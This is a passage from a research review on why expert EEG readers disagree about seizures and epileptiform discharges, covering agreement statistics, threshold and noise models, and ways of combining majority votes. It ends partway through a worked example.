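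Halford, Shiau and colleagues (2015), in *Inter-rater agreement on identification of electrographic seizures and periodic discharges*, criticised earlier tests, including one in which experts used ten-second samples pasted into presentation slides to judge whether comatose patients were having seizures. The samples were too short to show the background activity before a possible seizure, which readers need for comparison. A short sample may also begin after a pattern has started to evolve, so the reader sees a steady rhythm where a longer view would show a seizure.

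Some displays produce high agreement by leaving out detail, but agreement about how a display looks does not establish what the brain was doing. A spectrogram condenses a long EEG into a coloured chart of how strong each frequency is over time. In *A standardized nomenclature for spectrogram EEG patterns* (Zafar, Amorim and colleagues, 2020), ten readers sorted 115 spectrograms into seven visual categories. Their agreement on "solid flames", measured by Gwet's coefficient, was 0.94. But only 69% of solid flames corresponded to seizures or related patterns in the underlying EEG, and the figure for "irregular flames" was 39%.

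The rest of the recording can affect how readers label a single wave. An EEG needs more discharges to count as epileptiform if each one looks less typical, according to earlier work cited in *Spike count and morphology in the classification of epileptiform discharges*. A doubtful wave shown alone may therefore get a different label from the same wave shown with ten others like it. The effect of clinical information on disagreement is less certain. If every reader learns that a patient has epilepsy, they may all lean towards calling a doubtful wave epileptiform, which would raise agreement whether or not the label is right.

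### Twice as many electrodes

Some patients whose epilepsy does not respond to drugs have electrodes placed inside the skull to find the area where their seizures start, so that a surgeon can remove it. Chinedu-Eneh, Chiang and colleagues (2025), in *Influences of electrode density on intracranial seizure localisation*, tested whether experts agree more about this area when the electrodes are closer together. They used recordings of one seizure from each of ten patients, made with electrodes 4 to 5 millimetres apart. They then made a second version of each recording by dropping every other electrode along each line, which left the electrodes 8 to 10 millimetres apart.

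The number of lines on an ordinary EEG display would have revealed which version was which, so the researchers turned each version into a video. The videos hid the electrodes and used colours on an image of the patient's brain to show how intense the seizure activity was. Six epileptologists watched all 20 videos and outlined where they thought each seizure began. The order was random, except that they saw one version of every seizure before any of the other versions. They did not know that any seizure would appear twice.

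Mean kappa, calculated from whether two readers had marked the same pixels, was 0.49 with dense electrodes and 0.45 with sparse ones (estimated difference 0.044, 95% confidence interval 0.007 to 0.081). Doubling the density therefore closed about 8% of the gap between 0.45 and perfect agreement, and would close only 15% even at the top of the interval. Kappa averaged only 0.56 even when the same reader outlined the same seizure at both densities.

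More electrodes of this kind are therefore unlikely to bring experts close to full agreement. But the experiment varied only the electrode spacing on hardware that surgeons had already implanted, and did not add electrodes in parts of the brain that had none. The coloured video also removed the waveforms that experts normally read. We also can't infer from this experiment what would happen if a scalp EEG had 20 electrodes instead of ten.

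A better recording can also change the area readers mark without much changing how well they agree. Readers outlined areas about 25% larger with dense electrodes. In a computer simulation by Chinedu-Eneh and colleagues, where the true extent of the area was known, closer spacing always brought the estimate nearer to it. The estimate still fell short at a spacing of one millimetre, because the tissue between separate probes remained unmeasured.

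Muscle paralysis raised kappa by 0.41, about nine times as much. The two tasks differ too much for an exact comparison, but it makes sense that removing something that hides the signal helps more than adding detail to a signal readers can already see.

### What is normal for the patient

The same wave can be healthy in one patient and abnormal in another, so a reader has to judge it against what is normal for a person of that age, in that state. The EEG of a premature baby naturally pauses between bursts of activity, while similar pauses in an awake adult would be alarming. In babies, readers often have to decide whether the pauses are too long, so the five background classes in *Interrater agreement in the interpretation of neonatal electroencephalography in hypoxic‐ischemic encephalopathy* include "excessively discontinuous".

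Sleep creates a similar problem. Healthy sleepers produce vertex waves, which are sharp waves near the top of the head, and spindles, which are short bursts of faster rhythm. Zuev and colleagues note that normal sharp waves in sleep often resemble epileptiform activity. Drugs also change the background activity. Sedatives such as benzodiazepines add fast waves, and deep sedation can produce bursts separated by flat stretches, a pattern that would suggest severe brain injury in an unsedated patient. All 30 patients in the paralysis study were sedated, so the study could not measure how much the sedatives added to the disagreement.

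Similar waves can also indicate different conditions. Generalized periodic discharges are associated with seizures, but doctors have traditionally linked one subtype, "triphasic waves", to metabolic illness rather than seizures, according to *Generalized periodic discharges and 'triphasic waves'* (2016). A reader without the patient's blood results has to make this distinction from the shape of the wave.

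Lennox-Gastaut syndrome, a severe childhood epilepsy, shows how disease affects the labelling of single waves. It often develops gradually out of an earlier epilepsy, so its EEG has no fixed appearance. Hu, Rana and colleagues (2023), in *Interrater reliability of interictal EEG waveforms in Lennox–Gastaut Syndrome*, used a program to pick out 1,350 moments of strong activity in the sleep EEGs of 20 children with the syndrome and 20 healthy children. Two of three pediatric epileptologists independently viewed each event in a 15-second segment, chose one of nine labels for it, and said whether the child had the syndrome.

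Agreement between the experts (kappa) was 0.79 for the type of child and 0.56 for the type of wave. So the experts could usually tell that a segment was abnormal without agreeing on what the marked event was. Both raters chose spike and slow wave for 71% of the events that at least one of them gave that label. The figure was 49% for spindles, 28% for bursts of fast activity typical of the syndrome, and 12% for vertex waves. When only one rater labelled an event a fast burst, the other most often chose spike and slow wave (39%), muscle (22%), "nothing" (18%) or spindle (13%).

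The number of labels explains little of the disagreement. After Hu and colleagues merged the nine labels into three broad groups (pathological, normal and other), kappa rose only to 0.63. In 270 of the 439 disagreements, one rater answered "nothing" while the other named a wave. Researchers have not agreed on how tall, long or fast the typical fast bursts must be, and the sample included children at different stages of the disease, so it probably contained many imperfect examples. Raters would then have differed over how imperfect a wave could be and still receive the label.

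Disease alone does not make an EEG hard to read. In *Interictal and seizure‐onset scalp electroencephalographic patterns in malformations of cortical development*, readers of 34 EEGs from patients with one group of brain malformations agreed almost perfectly on isolated discharges. The intraclass correlation, which measures agreement on quantities and has a maximum of 1, was 0.98. It was about zero for several other patterns, but these were so rare in the sample that the figure is weak evidence of how well experts recognise them.

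### Patterns without a natural boundary

Seizures and seizure-like patterns differ in degree. Periodic discharges can speed up, slow down or begin to evolve within the same minute. The limit of 2.5 per second does not correspond to any visible change in the EEG, so two patterns on opposite sides of it can look more alike than two on the same side.

Seizure activity can also lack a clear starting time. *Pitfalls in EEG Analysis in Patients With Nonconvulsive Status Epilepticus* covers about 183 hours of EEG from patients with prolonged seizures that cause no convulsions. Readers marked 338 stretches of seizure activity and rated about as many "possible" as "definite". Slightly more than half appeared suddenly, within three seconds. The rest developed gradually, with no single moment of onset. In a separate group of patients whose doctors only suspected the condition, the readers agreed no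 better than chance.

Halford and colleagues measured disagreement about where events begin and end by giving eight experts 30 one-hour EEGs from 20 intensive-care patients. Seven of the eight read each recording, and they could change the montage and filters as in daily work. They marked the start and end of every seizure and every run of periodic discharges. Mean kappa was 0.58 for seizures and 0.38 for periodic discharges. Experts marked 153 seizures on average, but individual totals ranged from 81 to 283. Part of this range could arise because one expert may mark a single long seizure where another marks several short ones.

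Kappa treats each second separately, so Halford and colleagues also compared whole events. If one expert marks a seizure lasting *X* seconds, another marks one lasting *Y* seconds, and the two share *Z* seconds, their overlap is

*Z* / (*X* + *Y* − *Z*).

If the second expert marks both the start and the end of a seizure ten seconds later than the first, the overlap is 290/310, or 0.94, for a five-minute seizure, but 10/30, or 0.33, for a 20-second one. This is one reason why experts agree poorly on short seizures, as they did in the newborns studied by Stevenson and colleagues. The ten-second minimum for a seizure adds to the disagreement. If one reader times a pattern at nine seconds and another at eleven, they disagree about whether there was a seizure at all, although their timings differ by only two seconds.

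In one example from Halford and colleagues, two experts marked the same seizures in an hour of EEG, but their markings overlapped by only 54%. Across all the recordings, experts agreed more on whether an hour contained any seizure (70%) than on individual seizures (57%). The gap was wider for periodic discharges (54% against 31%).

Experts may have agreed less on periodic discharges partly because of the task, so the low agreement does not prove that these discharges are harder to recognise. At least one expert marked only representative examples instead of every run, and several complained that there was no label for brief rhythmic discharges, which in one EEG were on the borderline between the two categories.

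### Which waves divide experts?

In *Interictal epileptiform discharge characteristics underlying expert interrater agreement*, Bagheri, Dauwels and colleagues (2017) looked for measurable properties of a wave that predict how experts will judge it. Eighteen experts rated 235 possible epileptiform discharges from 200 patients on a scale from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The researchers had deliberately included difficult discharges and harmless waves that resemble discharges. Agreement was low, with an AC2 of 0.31.

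A program then calculated 5,538 features from the half-second around each wave's peak. Taller, steeper and briefer waves generally received higher scores. Wavelet features, which describe how strong the signal is at different frequencies and moments, were the best predictors, especially between 16 and 32 Hz. Predictions improved when the researchers rescaled each half-second to a common size, which suggests that experts respond to a wave's shape more than its height. Waves near the front and midline of the head also scored higher, but location had no clear link to how much experts disagreed.

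Most of the features with the strongest links to disagreement correlated negatively with it, so experts' scores varied less for waves that stood out more. The five-point scale explains part of this result. The standard deviation can be as large as 2 when the average score is 3, but it cannot exceed 0.87 when the average is 4.8, because nearly everyone must have answered 5.

A model using these features predicted the average score well, with a correlation of 0.87 on waves outside its training data. For the standard deviation of the scores, the correlation was only 0.62. The half-second around a wave therefore contains most of what determines the average score but less of what determines how much the readers disagree. Some of the unexplained variation in disagreement may come from the rest of the recording or from the readers. Some of it is also chance, since a standard deviation estimated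 from 18 scores is imprecise.

### Would a better recording settle the matter?

Doubt about whether a patient has epileptiform discharges can often be resolved with other evidence, such as video recordings of the patient's attacks. Kural, Duez and colleagues (2020), in *Criteria for defining interictal epileptiform discharges in EEG*, asked seven raters to judge sharp waves from 100 patients whose usual attacks had been captured on video and EEG. Those recordings showed who had epilepsy, independently of the raters' opinions of the waves. Requiring five of the six standard criteria identified 81% of patients with epilepsy and correctly ruled it out in 96% of those without it. Using a display that estimates where in the brain a wave comes from identified 85% and again ruled it out in 96% of those without it. If the sample had 54 patients with epilepsy and 46 without, which would fit these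 percentages, the display identified only two more patients with epilepsy than the criteria did.

No such evidence exists for some of the other questions. If a rhythm grows out of the background over 20 seconds, even a perfect recording would contain no exact starting point. A committee can choose one, for instance the moment when the rhythm reaches twice the height of the background. Experts who follow this rule would agree more often, but they would know nothing more about the patient. A model given only a short segment cannot easily tell such a gradual pattern from one that a longer recording would resolve, and both can appear as data uncertainty in its output.

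Existing studies can show that a particular improvement removes some doubt, but not how much would remain after every possible improvement. The 24% disagreement left after muscle paralysis does not measure unavoidable ambiguity, because the readers had no video and may also have been inconsistent or required different amounts of evidence. Chinedu-Eneh and colleagues showed each reader the same seizures twice, but always at different electrode densities, so the self-agreement of 0.56 mixes the effect of the electrodes with ordinary inconsistency. Halford and colleagues had no repeat readings. Separating these causes would require the same experts to read the same stretches at least twice at each level of recording quality, and their readings would need to be checked against independent evidence wherever it exists.

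## Do experts see different things, or draw the line in different places?

Two experts can disagree about a clean segment because one sees a rhythm that evolves and the other sees a steady one. They may also see the same slight evolution but disagree about whether it is enough to call the pattern a seizure. Experts may need training in what to look for in the first case, while in the second they could agree by adopting a common threshold.

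### A model of one reader's decision

Harid, Jing and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring expertise in identifying interictal epileptiform discharges*, describe a reader with two numbers, a noise level and a threshold. The reader perceives *z* + *n*, where *z* is the strength of the evidence that a wave is epileptiform and *n* is the noise, and answers "yes" if the sum exceeds the reader's threshold *u*. A skilled reader has little noise. A reader with a low threshold is an "over-caller", who answers "yes" more often than colleagues, and a reader with a high threshold is an "under-caller". The same description works for seizures or any other yes-or-no label.

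Suppose that thresholds in a large pool of experts follow a normal distribution with mean *μ* and standard deviation *τ*, and that the noise is normal with mean zero and standard deviation *σ*. The expected vote share for "yes" is then

vote share = Φ[(*z* − *μ*) / √(*τ*² + *σ*²)],

where Φ(*x*) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below *x*. If *z* is half a unit above the mean threshold, the thresholds have a spread of 1 and the noise is 0.5, the expression in brackets is 0.5/√1.25, or 0.45, and the vote share is about 0.67. A third of the experts answer "no" even though the evidence exceeds the average threshold.

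The formula contains only the sum of *τ*² and *σ*². A threshold spread of 0.5 and noise of 1 would also give 0.67, so we cannot tell from the votes on one wave which of the two divided the experts. Repeat readings can help if the noise varies afresh with each reading. Two experts agree half the time on a wave exactly at the mean threshold, with either pair of values. But an expert who judges that wave twice will repeat the first answer about 80% of the time when the spread is 1 and the noise 0.5, and 56% of the time when the two values are swapped.

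Another test compares two readers over many recordings. If they differed only in threshold and had no noise, every recording that the stricter reader called positive would also be positive for the other. In the routine EEGs that Beuchat and colleagues collected, the technologists reported seizures in 24 recordings where the neurophysiologists reported none, and the neurophysiologists reported seizures in 20 where the technologists reported none. A difference in threshold between the two groups explains the surplus of four. The other 40 disagreements suggest noise or different ideas of what a seizure looks like, although each group had several readers, whose thresholds may have differed.

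### Single waves

In their 2020 study of epileptiform discharges, Jing and colleagues tested whether different thresholds could explain the disagreement. Nine experts searched 991 EEGs whose reports mentioned discharges and marked 87,636 candidates, including doubtful ones, as instructed. A program sorted these into 12,602 groups of similar shape. The researchers took one wave from each group and added 660 waves from EEGs reported as free of discharges, for a total of 13,262. Eight experts then answered "yes" or "no" for every wave. Pairs of experts agreed on 72.4% of waves on average, with an AC1 of 0.487.

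Agreement between pairs of experts ranged from 38% to 87% of waves. The two experts who agreed least with the rest agreed with each other on 76% of waves, more than either did with anyone else, as we would expect if their thresholds were both well above the group's or both well below it. Pairs among the other six agreed on 83% of waves on average. Compared with the whole group's votes, two of the eight experts were over-callers, two were under-callers and four were close to the group.

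To test the idea directly, Jing and colleagues described each wave by 23 measurements of its height, duration, steepness, area and similarity across channels. They fitted one statistical model to the votes of all eight experts, and it kept ten of these measurements. The model estimated the probability that an expert would vote "yes" on each wave. The researchers then found the cut-off that best reproduced each expert's votes, which was 0.82 for one expert and 0.24 for another.

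With these personal cut-offs, the shared model reproduced a median of 80% of an expert's votes (range 73% to 88%). Jing and colleagues also fitted a separate model for each expert, which could weight the measurements differently. For all eight experts, the separate model's accuracy matched the shared model's to two decimal places. If one expert had relied mainly on steepness and another on the slow wave that follows, the separate models should have been more accurate than the shared one.

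About a fifth of the votes remain unexplained, however. Given one wave that an expert accepted and one that an expert rejected, the shared model ranked them correctly only 78% of the time. The measurements describe the wave and leave out most of the ten seconds of EEG that the experts saw around it. If experts reacted differently to that background, the personal models would not have captured it. High accuracy is also easy to reach for experts who accept very few or very many waves. If an expert accepts one wave in ten, a model that always predicts "no" is right 90% of the time. Nine of the 11 experts who took part in the study's two phases had trained at the same institution, which probably made their criteria more alike.

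Jing and colleagues also point out that experts' counts of discharges per EEG had an average correlation of 0.96. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because some EEGs had far more candidate waves than others, and even experts who answered at random would have accepted more waves in those EEGs.

Harid and colleagues used the same collection of waves to estimate the noise and threshold of each of 29 new readers. Each reader judged up to 1,000 waves, spread evenly over the nine possible vote counts (0 to 8) from the original eight experts. They took the original vote share *p* as the truth and expressed the evidence as *z* = ln[*p* / (1 − *p*)]. They searched for the noise and threshold that best reproduced each reader's rates of correct and false "yes" answers. In the table, the area under the curve measures how well a reader separates discharges from other waves, whatever the threshold;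 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfect separation.

| Readers | Median noise | Range of thresholds | Median area under the curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 new experts | 1.26 | −0.25 to 0.41 | 0.89 |
| 7 experienced readers without specialist training | 1.54 | −0.30 to 0.47 | 0.85 |
| 13 novices | 2.66 | −2.02 to 0.55 | 0.74 |
| New experts and the original eight together | 1.20 | −2.02 to 2.03 | 0.90 |

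Noise falls with experience. More surprisingly, the new experts' thresholds differed little from one another, while those of the original eight differed widely. A threshold of 2 on this scale corresponds to a vote share of 88%, and −2 to a share of 12%. Individually, the original eight accepted between 29% and 99% of majority-approved waves, while the new experts accepted between 74% and 88%.

Feedback may explain the difference. After each answer, the new readers saw a smiling, neutral or frowning face, depending on how the original eight experts had voted. This could have pulled the new readers' thresholds towards those of the original experts, but the test had no comparison group without feedback, and the original experts judged a different mix of waves.

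Thresholds mattered little among the new experts. The standard deviation of their thresholds cannot exceed half the range, or 0.33, so thresholds contributed no more than about 6% of the combined variance *τ*² + *σ*². The rest was noise, which here includes any departure from the original votes that a threshold does not explain. No expert deliberately judged the same wave twice, so one with firm but unusual opinions about certain waves would be indistinguishable from one who answers inconsistently.

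### Seizures and seizure-like patterns

In *Interrater Reliability of Expert Electroencephalographers Identifying Seizures and Rhythmic and Periodic Patterns*, Jing, Ge and colleagues (2023) had 30 experts label 50,697 ten-second segments as a seizure, one of the four seizure-like patterns or "other". Each expert labelled between 1,002 and 45,267 segments. Pairs of experts agreed on 52% of segments, with a kappa of 42%. The experts came from 18 institutions, so shared training is a less likely explanation for the result.

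For each label, the researchers compared each expert's true positive rate with their false positive rate. For seizures, the true positive rate is the share of segments the group called seizures that the expert also called seizures. The false positive rate is the share of all other segments that the expert called seizures. A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve shows every pair of rates that a reader of a given skill can reach by moving their threshold. Suppose that perceived evidence averages 2 for seizures and 0 for everything else, with a standard deviation of 1. A reader with a threshold of 0.5 has a true positive rate of 93% and a false positive rate of 31%. Raising the threshold to 1.5 lowers these rates to 69% and 7%. Both points lie on the same curve. A less skilled reader would be on a lower curve.

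A single ROC curve explained a median of 95% of the variation in the experts' rates (range 93% to 98%). Jing and colleagues conclude that experts vary mostly in their thresholds and much less in their expertise.

This is good evidence about why some experts use a label more often than others, but weaker evidence about why two experts disagree on a particular segment, because an expert's rates don't show which segments the expert got wrong. Two experts can be at the same point on the curve and still make different mistakes. For example, if each catches 80% of seizures and their misses are independent, they agree on only 68% of seizures (both catch 64% and both miss 4%).

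The single curve also did less well when the researchers compared the true positive rate with precision, which is the share of an expert's "seizure" labels that the group supports. It explained a median of 75% of the variation (range 59% to 89%). Small differences in the false positive rate affect precision more when a pattern is rare. If 5% of segments are seizures and two experts each catch 80% of them, with false positive rates of 2% and 4%, their points almost coincide on an ROC plot, but their precision is 68% and 51%. Some differences in skill may therefore be hard to see in the 95% figure. The 75% figure could also be lower because the experts labelled different sets of segments, in which each pattern may have been more or less common.

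### Diagnosing epilepsy from a case description

For *Noise in the diagnosis of epilepsy by experts*, 20 epileptologists from five countries read 50 case descriptions twice, at least 30 days apart. They first rated the likelihood of epilepsy as low, intermediate or high, based on the patient's history and examination. In about 68% of judgments they chose "intermediate". They then saw 10 to 20 seconds of the patient's EEG and, where available, a summary of brain imaging, and had to answer yes or no. A rating of low or high counted as the final diagnosis.

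The researchers divided the variation in the answers into four parts:

- Signal is the variation between cases, some of which lead far more experts to diagnose epilepsy than others.
- Level noise is the variation between experts in how readily they diagnose epilepsy overall. It corresponds to the spread of thresholds.
- Pattern noise comes from an expert's stable reactions to particular cases. For example, one expert may give unusual weight to a loss of bladder control during attacks.
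- Occasion noise is the variation between one expert's answers to the same case at different times.

| | Signal | Level noise | Pattern noise | Occasion noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First answer, from history and examination | 66% | 23% | 10% | 1% |
| Final diagnosis | 69% | 5% | 24% | 1% |

Level noise was the largest source of noise in the first answers. Over the two occasions, individual experts were ready to diagnose epilepsy without tests in anywhere from 0 to 17 of the 50 cases. Some of this variation probably reflects how much experts like to have an EEG before committing to a diagnosis, rather than which patients they believe have epilepsy. Once test results were available and the experts had to decide, level noise fell to 5%. Pattern noise, which reflects experts' stable personal reactions to particular cases, rose to 24% and became the largest source.

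The 1% for occasion noise is harder to accept, because experts reversed their final diagnosis in 162 of 1,000 pairs of readings (16%), while two different experts disagreed 26% of the time. The paper's explanation is that most reversals concern cases near an expert's tipping point, where a little noise can change the answer.

A calculation with the threshold model casts doubt on this. Suppose all four parts follow normal distributions and half of the answers are "yes" (in the study, 47% were). Two answers to the same case then differ with probability arccos(*ρ*)/π, where *ρ* is the fraction of the variance they share. Two experts share only the signal, so *ρ* is about 0.70 and they should disagree 25% of the time, close to the observed 26%. Two answers from the same expert share everything except occasion noise. With *ρ* at 0.99, fewer than 5% of diagnoses should change, but 16% did. To produce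 that many reversals, occasion noise would have to be about 13% of the variance, leaving about 13% for pattern noise.

The earlier formula for repeat readings leads to a similar conclusion without assuming normal distributions. Of the 26 points of disagreement between experts, 16 would remain even if the experts were interchangeable. Lasting differences between them, in level or pattern, account for the other 10. Pattern noise still appears larger than level noise in the final diagnoses, but its lead over occasion noise depends on the method of analysis.

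### Do the findings conflict?

The results look contradictory mainly because the studies divide disagreement into different components. In the threshold model, *τ*² corresponds to level noise, while *σ*² combines pattern and occasion noise. According to the published shares, thresholds accounted for 23 of the 34 points of noise in the first answers (68%) but 5 of 30 in the final diagnoses (17%). The same experts judged the same patients, so how much thresholds matter depends on the question and the information available.

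Experts can also share a ROC curve despite a great deal of pattern noise. An expert may be too ready to see seizures in one kind of patient and too reluctant in another. These tendencies can cancel out, leaving the expert with ordinary overall rates and therefore an unremarkable point on the curve.

The discharge study comes closer to a real conflict, since each expert's personal model should have detected that expert's own reactions to the shape of a wave. The difference in task is a plausible explanation. A single wave has only a few visible features, and specialists learn to judge them in similar ways. A case description contains the patient's age, the course of the attacks, the family history and perhaps test results, so experts have many more chances to weigh the evidence differently.

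A patient's history can change how experts read an EEG. Yuan, Sheikh and colleagues (2025), in *"History Bias" in the Interpretation of EEG by Experts*, had 12 experts read 25 full EEGs knowing only each patient's age and sex, and again at least 60 days later with a clinical history. In the 14 cases where the history suggested epilepsy, 30 of the 168 answers (18%) changed from normal to abnormal, and nine (5%) changed the other way. The net change of 21 answers, or one in eight, is a rough estimate of the history's effect. In the threshold model, such a history lowers the threshold for calling an EEG abnormal. If it does so more for some experts than for others, it also adds pattern noise.

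Repeat readings of single waves support the idea that experts have lasting thresholds, and this evidence does not rely on a fitted model. Yuan and colleagues showed nine experts 200 waves twice. The experts' agreement with themselves averaged a kappa of 0.67, and the AC1 between experts was 0.48. If about half of the answers were positive, experts changed their own answers on roughly 16% of waves and differed from one another on 26%, just as in the diagnosis study.

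Yuan and colleagues also used the 100 waves that earlier experts had voted on to calculate an over-calling index for each expert, with negative values meaning under-calling. The strongest over-caller scored 61 in the first round and 59 in the second, and the strongest under-caller scored −61 and −63. Across all nine experts, the correlation between rounds was 0.96. Experts therefore seem to be consistent in how readily they say "yes", at least for single waves and over weeks.

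### Adjusting thresholds or retraining readers

The figures below are rough estimates of what each remedy could achieve. They come from the formula arccos(*ρ*)/π, taking the diagnosis study's published shares at face value and assuming an even split between "yes" and "no".

| Expected disagreement between two experts | Now | Without level noise | Without pattern noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shares as in the first answers | 27% | 17% | 24% |
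| Shares as in the final diagnosis | 25% | 24% | 13% |

Giving all experts the same threshold would reduce disagreement a good deal in the first situation but hardly at all in the second. Removing pattern noise from the final diagnoses looks more promising, but if occasion noise is really 13%, disagreement would fall only to about 21%. Neither remedy would stop an expert from giving different answers on different days.

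One way to adjust readers' thresholds is to show them how often they call a wave epileptiform compared with their colleagues. Harid and colleagues suggest doing this over a longer period. The narrow range of thresholds among the new experts is encouraging, but a proper test would randomly assign readers to receive feedback or not, then check later whether any effect lasted.

A written rule seems less effective. In the second round of the 200-wave experiment, the experts applied the six standard criteria and were reminded of the usual minimum of four. Agreement did not improve (AC1 was 0.48 before and 0.47 after). All nine experts became stricter, as measured by the over-calling index, but the differences between them hardly changed.

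The experts followed the rule, departing from it for a median of only seven waves out of 200. Agreement was poor because they differed on whether a wave met each criterion. Their agreement (AC1) was 0.58 for the slow wave that follows a discharge, 0.44 for a pointed shape and 0.27 to 0.34 for the other four criteria. A shared cut-off on the total cannot produce agreement if experts apply different standards for "pointed" or "disrupts the background".

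Requiring more criteria raises agreement, but much of the increase comes from nearly everyone answering "no" to nearly everything, which raises AC1. With a minimum of five criteria, AC1 would have been 0.59, but the majority of the nine experts would have recognised only 45% of the true discharges, compared with 74% for their actual answers. With all six required, AC1 would have been 0.78 and the majority would have recognised only 15%.

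To reduce pattern noise, *Noise in the diagnosis of epilepsy by experts* recommends that doctors score the parts of a case separately and combine the scores by a fixed rule. The six criteria already work this way, but they did not bring experts closer together in the experiment above. More thorough training might do so. All nine experts knew the criteria beforehand, but fewer than half watched any given teaching video. Yuan and colleagues cite a study in which hands-on teaching of the criteria raised the agreement of seven trainees to about the level of experts, although general practice in reading EEGs may have caused part of the gain.

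Even if every reader could adopt the same threshold, someone would have to choose it. Let *p* be the probability that a wave is truly epileptiform. Calling it epileptiform is the better choice when *p* times the harm of a miss exceeds (1 − *p*) times the harm of a false alarm, so the best threshold is

harm of a false alarm / (harm of a false alarm + harm of a miss).

If a miss and a false alarm are equally harmful, the threshold is 0.5. If a miss is three times as harmful, the threshold drops to 0.25, close to the cut-off of 0.24 that fitted one expert in the discharge study. The cut-off of 0.82 would suit someone who considers a false alarm about four and a half times as harmful as a miss. This comparison is only approximate, because the model in that study estimated the probability of a "yes" vote, not the probability that a discharge is real. Still, two equally skilled experts can have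 defensible reasons for different thresholds. Harid and colleagues acknowledge that it would be hard to establish which is correct, and suggest that readers could report a graded judgment instead of a yes or no.

The majority's threshold is also not necessarily a good one to copy. In 11 of the 50 cases in the diagnosis study, most judgments contradicted the established diagnosis, and in eight of those at least three-quarters did. The researchers deliberately included hard cases, so this is not the error rate of ordinary practice. For 32 of the 50 patients, the established diagnosis rested on clinical follow-up instead of a recorded attack, and some of these diagnoses could be wrong. Six of the 11 patients had epilepsy according to the established diagnosis and five did not, so a lower threshold for diagnosing epilepsy would have helped with the six but made matters worse for the five. Those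 patients needed better evidence, such as a video and EEG recording of an attack, which the researchers recommend seeking early in difficult cases.

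## What does a majority label hide, and can the votes be combined better?

A majority label is the same whether the vote was six to four or unanimous, so someone who receives only the label can't tell a disputed segment from an obvious one. Both kinds are common. *Evaluating crowdsourcing for ICU EEG annotation* (Kong, Nascimento and colleagues, 2025) used majority labels from segments that at least ten of Jing and colleagues' 30 experts had read. In 35% of these segments, the winning class had more than 80% of the votes, and in another 13%, the top two classes were less than ten percentage points apart.

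Even over many segments, a pattern that often comes second can be much rarer in the majority labels than in the votes. If 100 segments each receive six votes for lateralized periodic discharges and four for seizure, none is labelled a seizure, although 40% of the votes were for seizure. Tie-breaking can also distort the labels. Kong and colleagues broke the few ties in a fixed order, with seizure first and "other" last, so a segment with five votes for seizure and five for "other" was labelled a seizure.

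Vote shares show how the panel split but not how each reader voted. If the four dissenters are the panel's strictest readers, the split probably reflects their thresholds. If they have no history of strictness, it suggests that the segment itself is unclear. Distinguishing these cases requires each reader's individual votes, but even those cannot reveal a mistake that most readers share, as happened in about a fifth of the cases in the epilepsy diagnosis study.

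### When is a majority better than one reader?

The classic argument for majorities comes from the Marquis de Condorcet, who published it in 1785. Suppose a question has two possible answers, each of *n* readers is right with probability *p*, and they err independently. If *n* is odd, the majority is right with probability

Σ C(*n*, *k*) *p*ᵏ (1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed from *k* = (*n* + 1)/2 to *n*,

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* readers out of *n*. If three readers are each right 70% of the time, all three are right with probability 0.343 and exactly two with probability 0.441, so the majority is right 78% of the time.

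| How often each reader is right | 1 reader | 3 readers | 9 readers | 25 readers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% on every segment | 80% | 90% | 98% | Over 99.9% |
| 70% on every segment | 70% | 78% | 90% | 98% |
| 40% on every segment | 40% | 35% | 27% | 15% |
| 80% on three-quarters of segments, 40% on the rest | 70% | 76% | 80% | 79% |

In *Confidence in the Qualified Crowd*, Freitas, Nguyen and Bosl apply this argument to EEG and conclude that adding annotators makes labels more and more reliable, provided each annotator is right more than half the time. But annotators can be right more than half the time on average and less than half the time on hard segments, where adding more of them makes the majority label less reliable.

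The readers in the last row of the table are right 70% of the time overall, but a majority vote of nine is right only 80% of the time, compared with 90% in the second row. As the panel grows further, its accuracy falls towards 75%, because it gets nearly every easy segment right and nearly every hard one wrong.

With more than two classes, a majority label can be right even when most readers are wrong, but only if the wrong votes are split among different classes.

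### Why readers don't err independently

Independence here means that, given the true answer, one reader's mistake does not make another's more likely. Readers who trained in the same department may have learned the same rule about how much a rhythm must evolve to count as a seizure. If the rule is wrong, they will tend to mislabel the same segments, and the second reader's vote adds little to the first. Readers who trained separately can also make the same mistakes, because anyone with a high threshold will miss the fainter seizures.

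We can express this as a loss of readers. If *r* is the correlation between any two readers' errors, a vote share from *n* readers is only as precise as one from

*n* / [1 + (*n* − 1)*r*]

independent readers. With a correlation of 0.2, nine readers are worth about three and a half, and no panel, however large, is worth more than five.

There is some evidence that a shared background makes readers vote alike. In *Understanding Expert Disagreement in Medical Data Analysis through Structured Adjudication* (2019), Schaekermann, Beaton and colleagues randomly divided 36 sleep technologists into 12 panels of three, and each panel scored a different patient's overnight recording. The odds of a dispute over an epoch were about twice as high in panels that mixed technologists with more and less than five years of experience, and about 1.4 times as high in panels whose members came from different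 places.

This fits the finding from the Sleep Revolution project that scorers from the same centre agreed best. However, 12 nights are too few to rule out that an apparent effect of the panel came from an unusually difficult night. The true sleep stages were also unknown, so the study can't show whether similar readers agreed because they made the same mistakes or because they were right. Still, it seems safer to recruit nine readers from several centres than nine from one.

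### Estimating each reader's reliability

If some readers are more accurate than others, their votes should count for more, but it is hard to tell who is more accurate when nobody knows the correct answers. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, proposed estimating the answers and the readers' error rates together. In their data, five anaesthetists read forms about 45 patients awaiting surgery and rated each patient's health on a four-point scale. One of the five rated every form three times.

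The method describes each reader by an error matrix, which contains the probability that the reader gives each label for each true class. For a yes-or-no question, the reader's true and false positive rates are enough to fill in the matrix. In the invented example below, four readers have judged eight segments. The last three columns show the estimated probability that each segment is a seizure.

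| Segment | A | B | C | D | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| 2 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| 3 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| 4 | Yes | Yes | No | No | 0.50 | 0.76 | 0.97 |
| 5 | No | No | Yes | Yes | 0.50 | 0.24 | 0.03 |
| 6 | No | No | No | Yes | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| 7 | No | No | Yes | No | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.02 |
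| 8 | No | No | No | No | 0.00 | 0.04 | 0.01 |

1. Estimate the true labels. The vote shares serve as a first guess, so segment 4 starts at 0.50.
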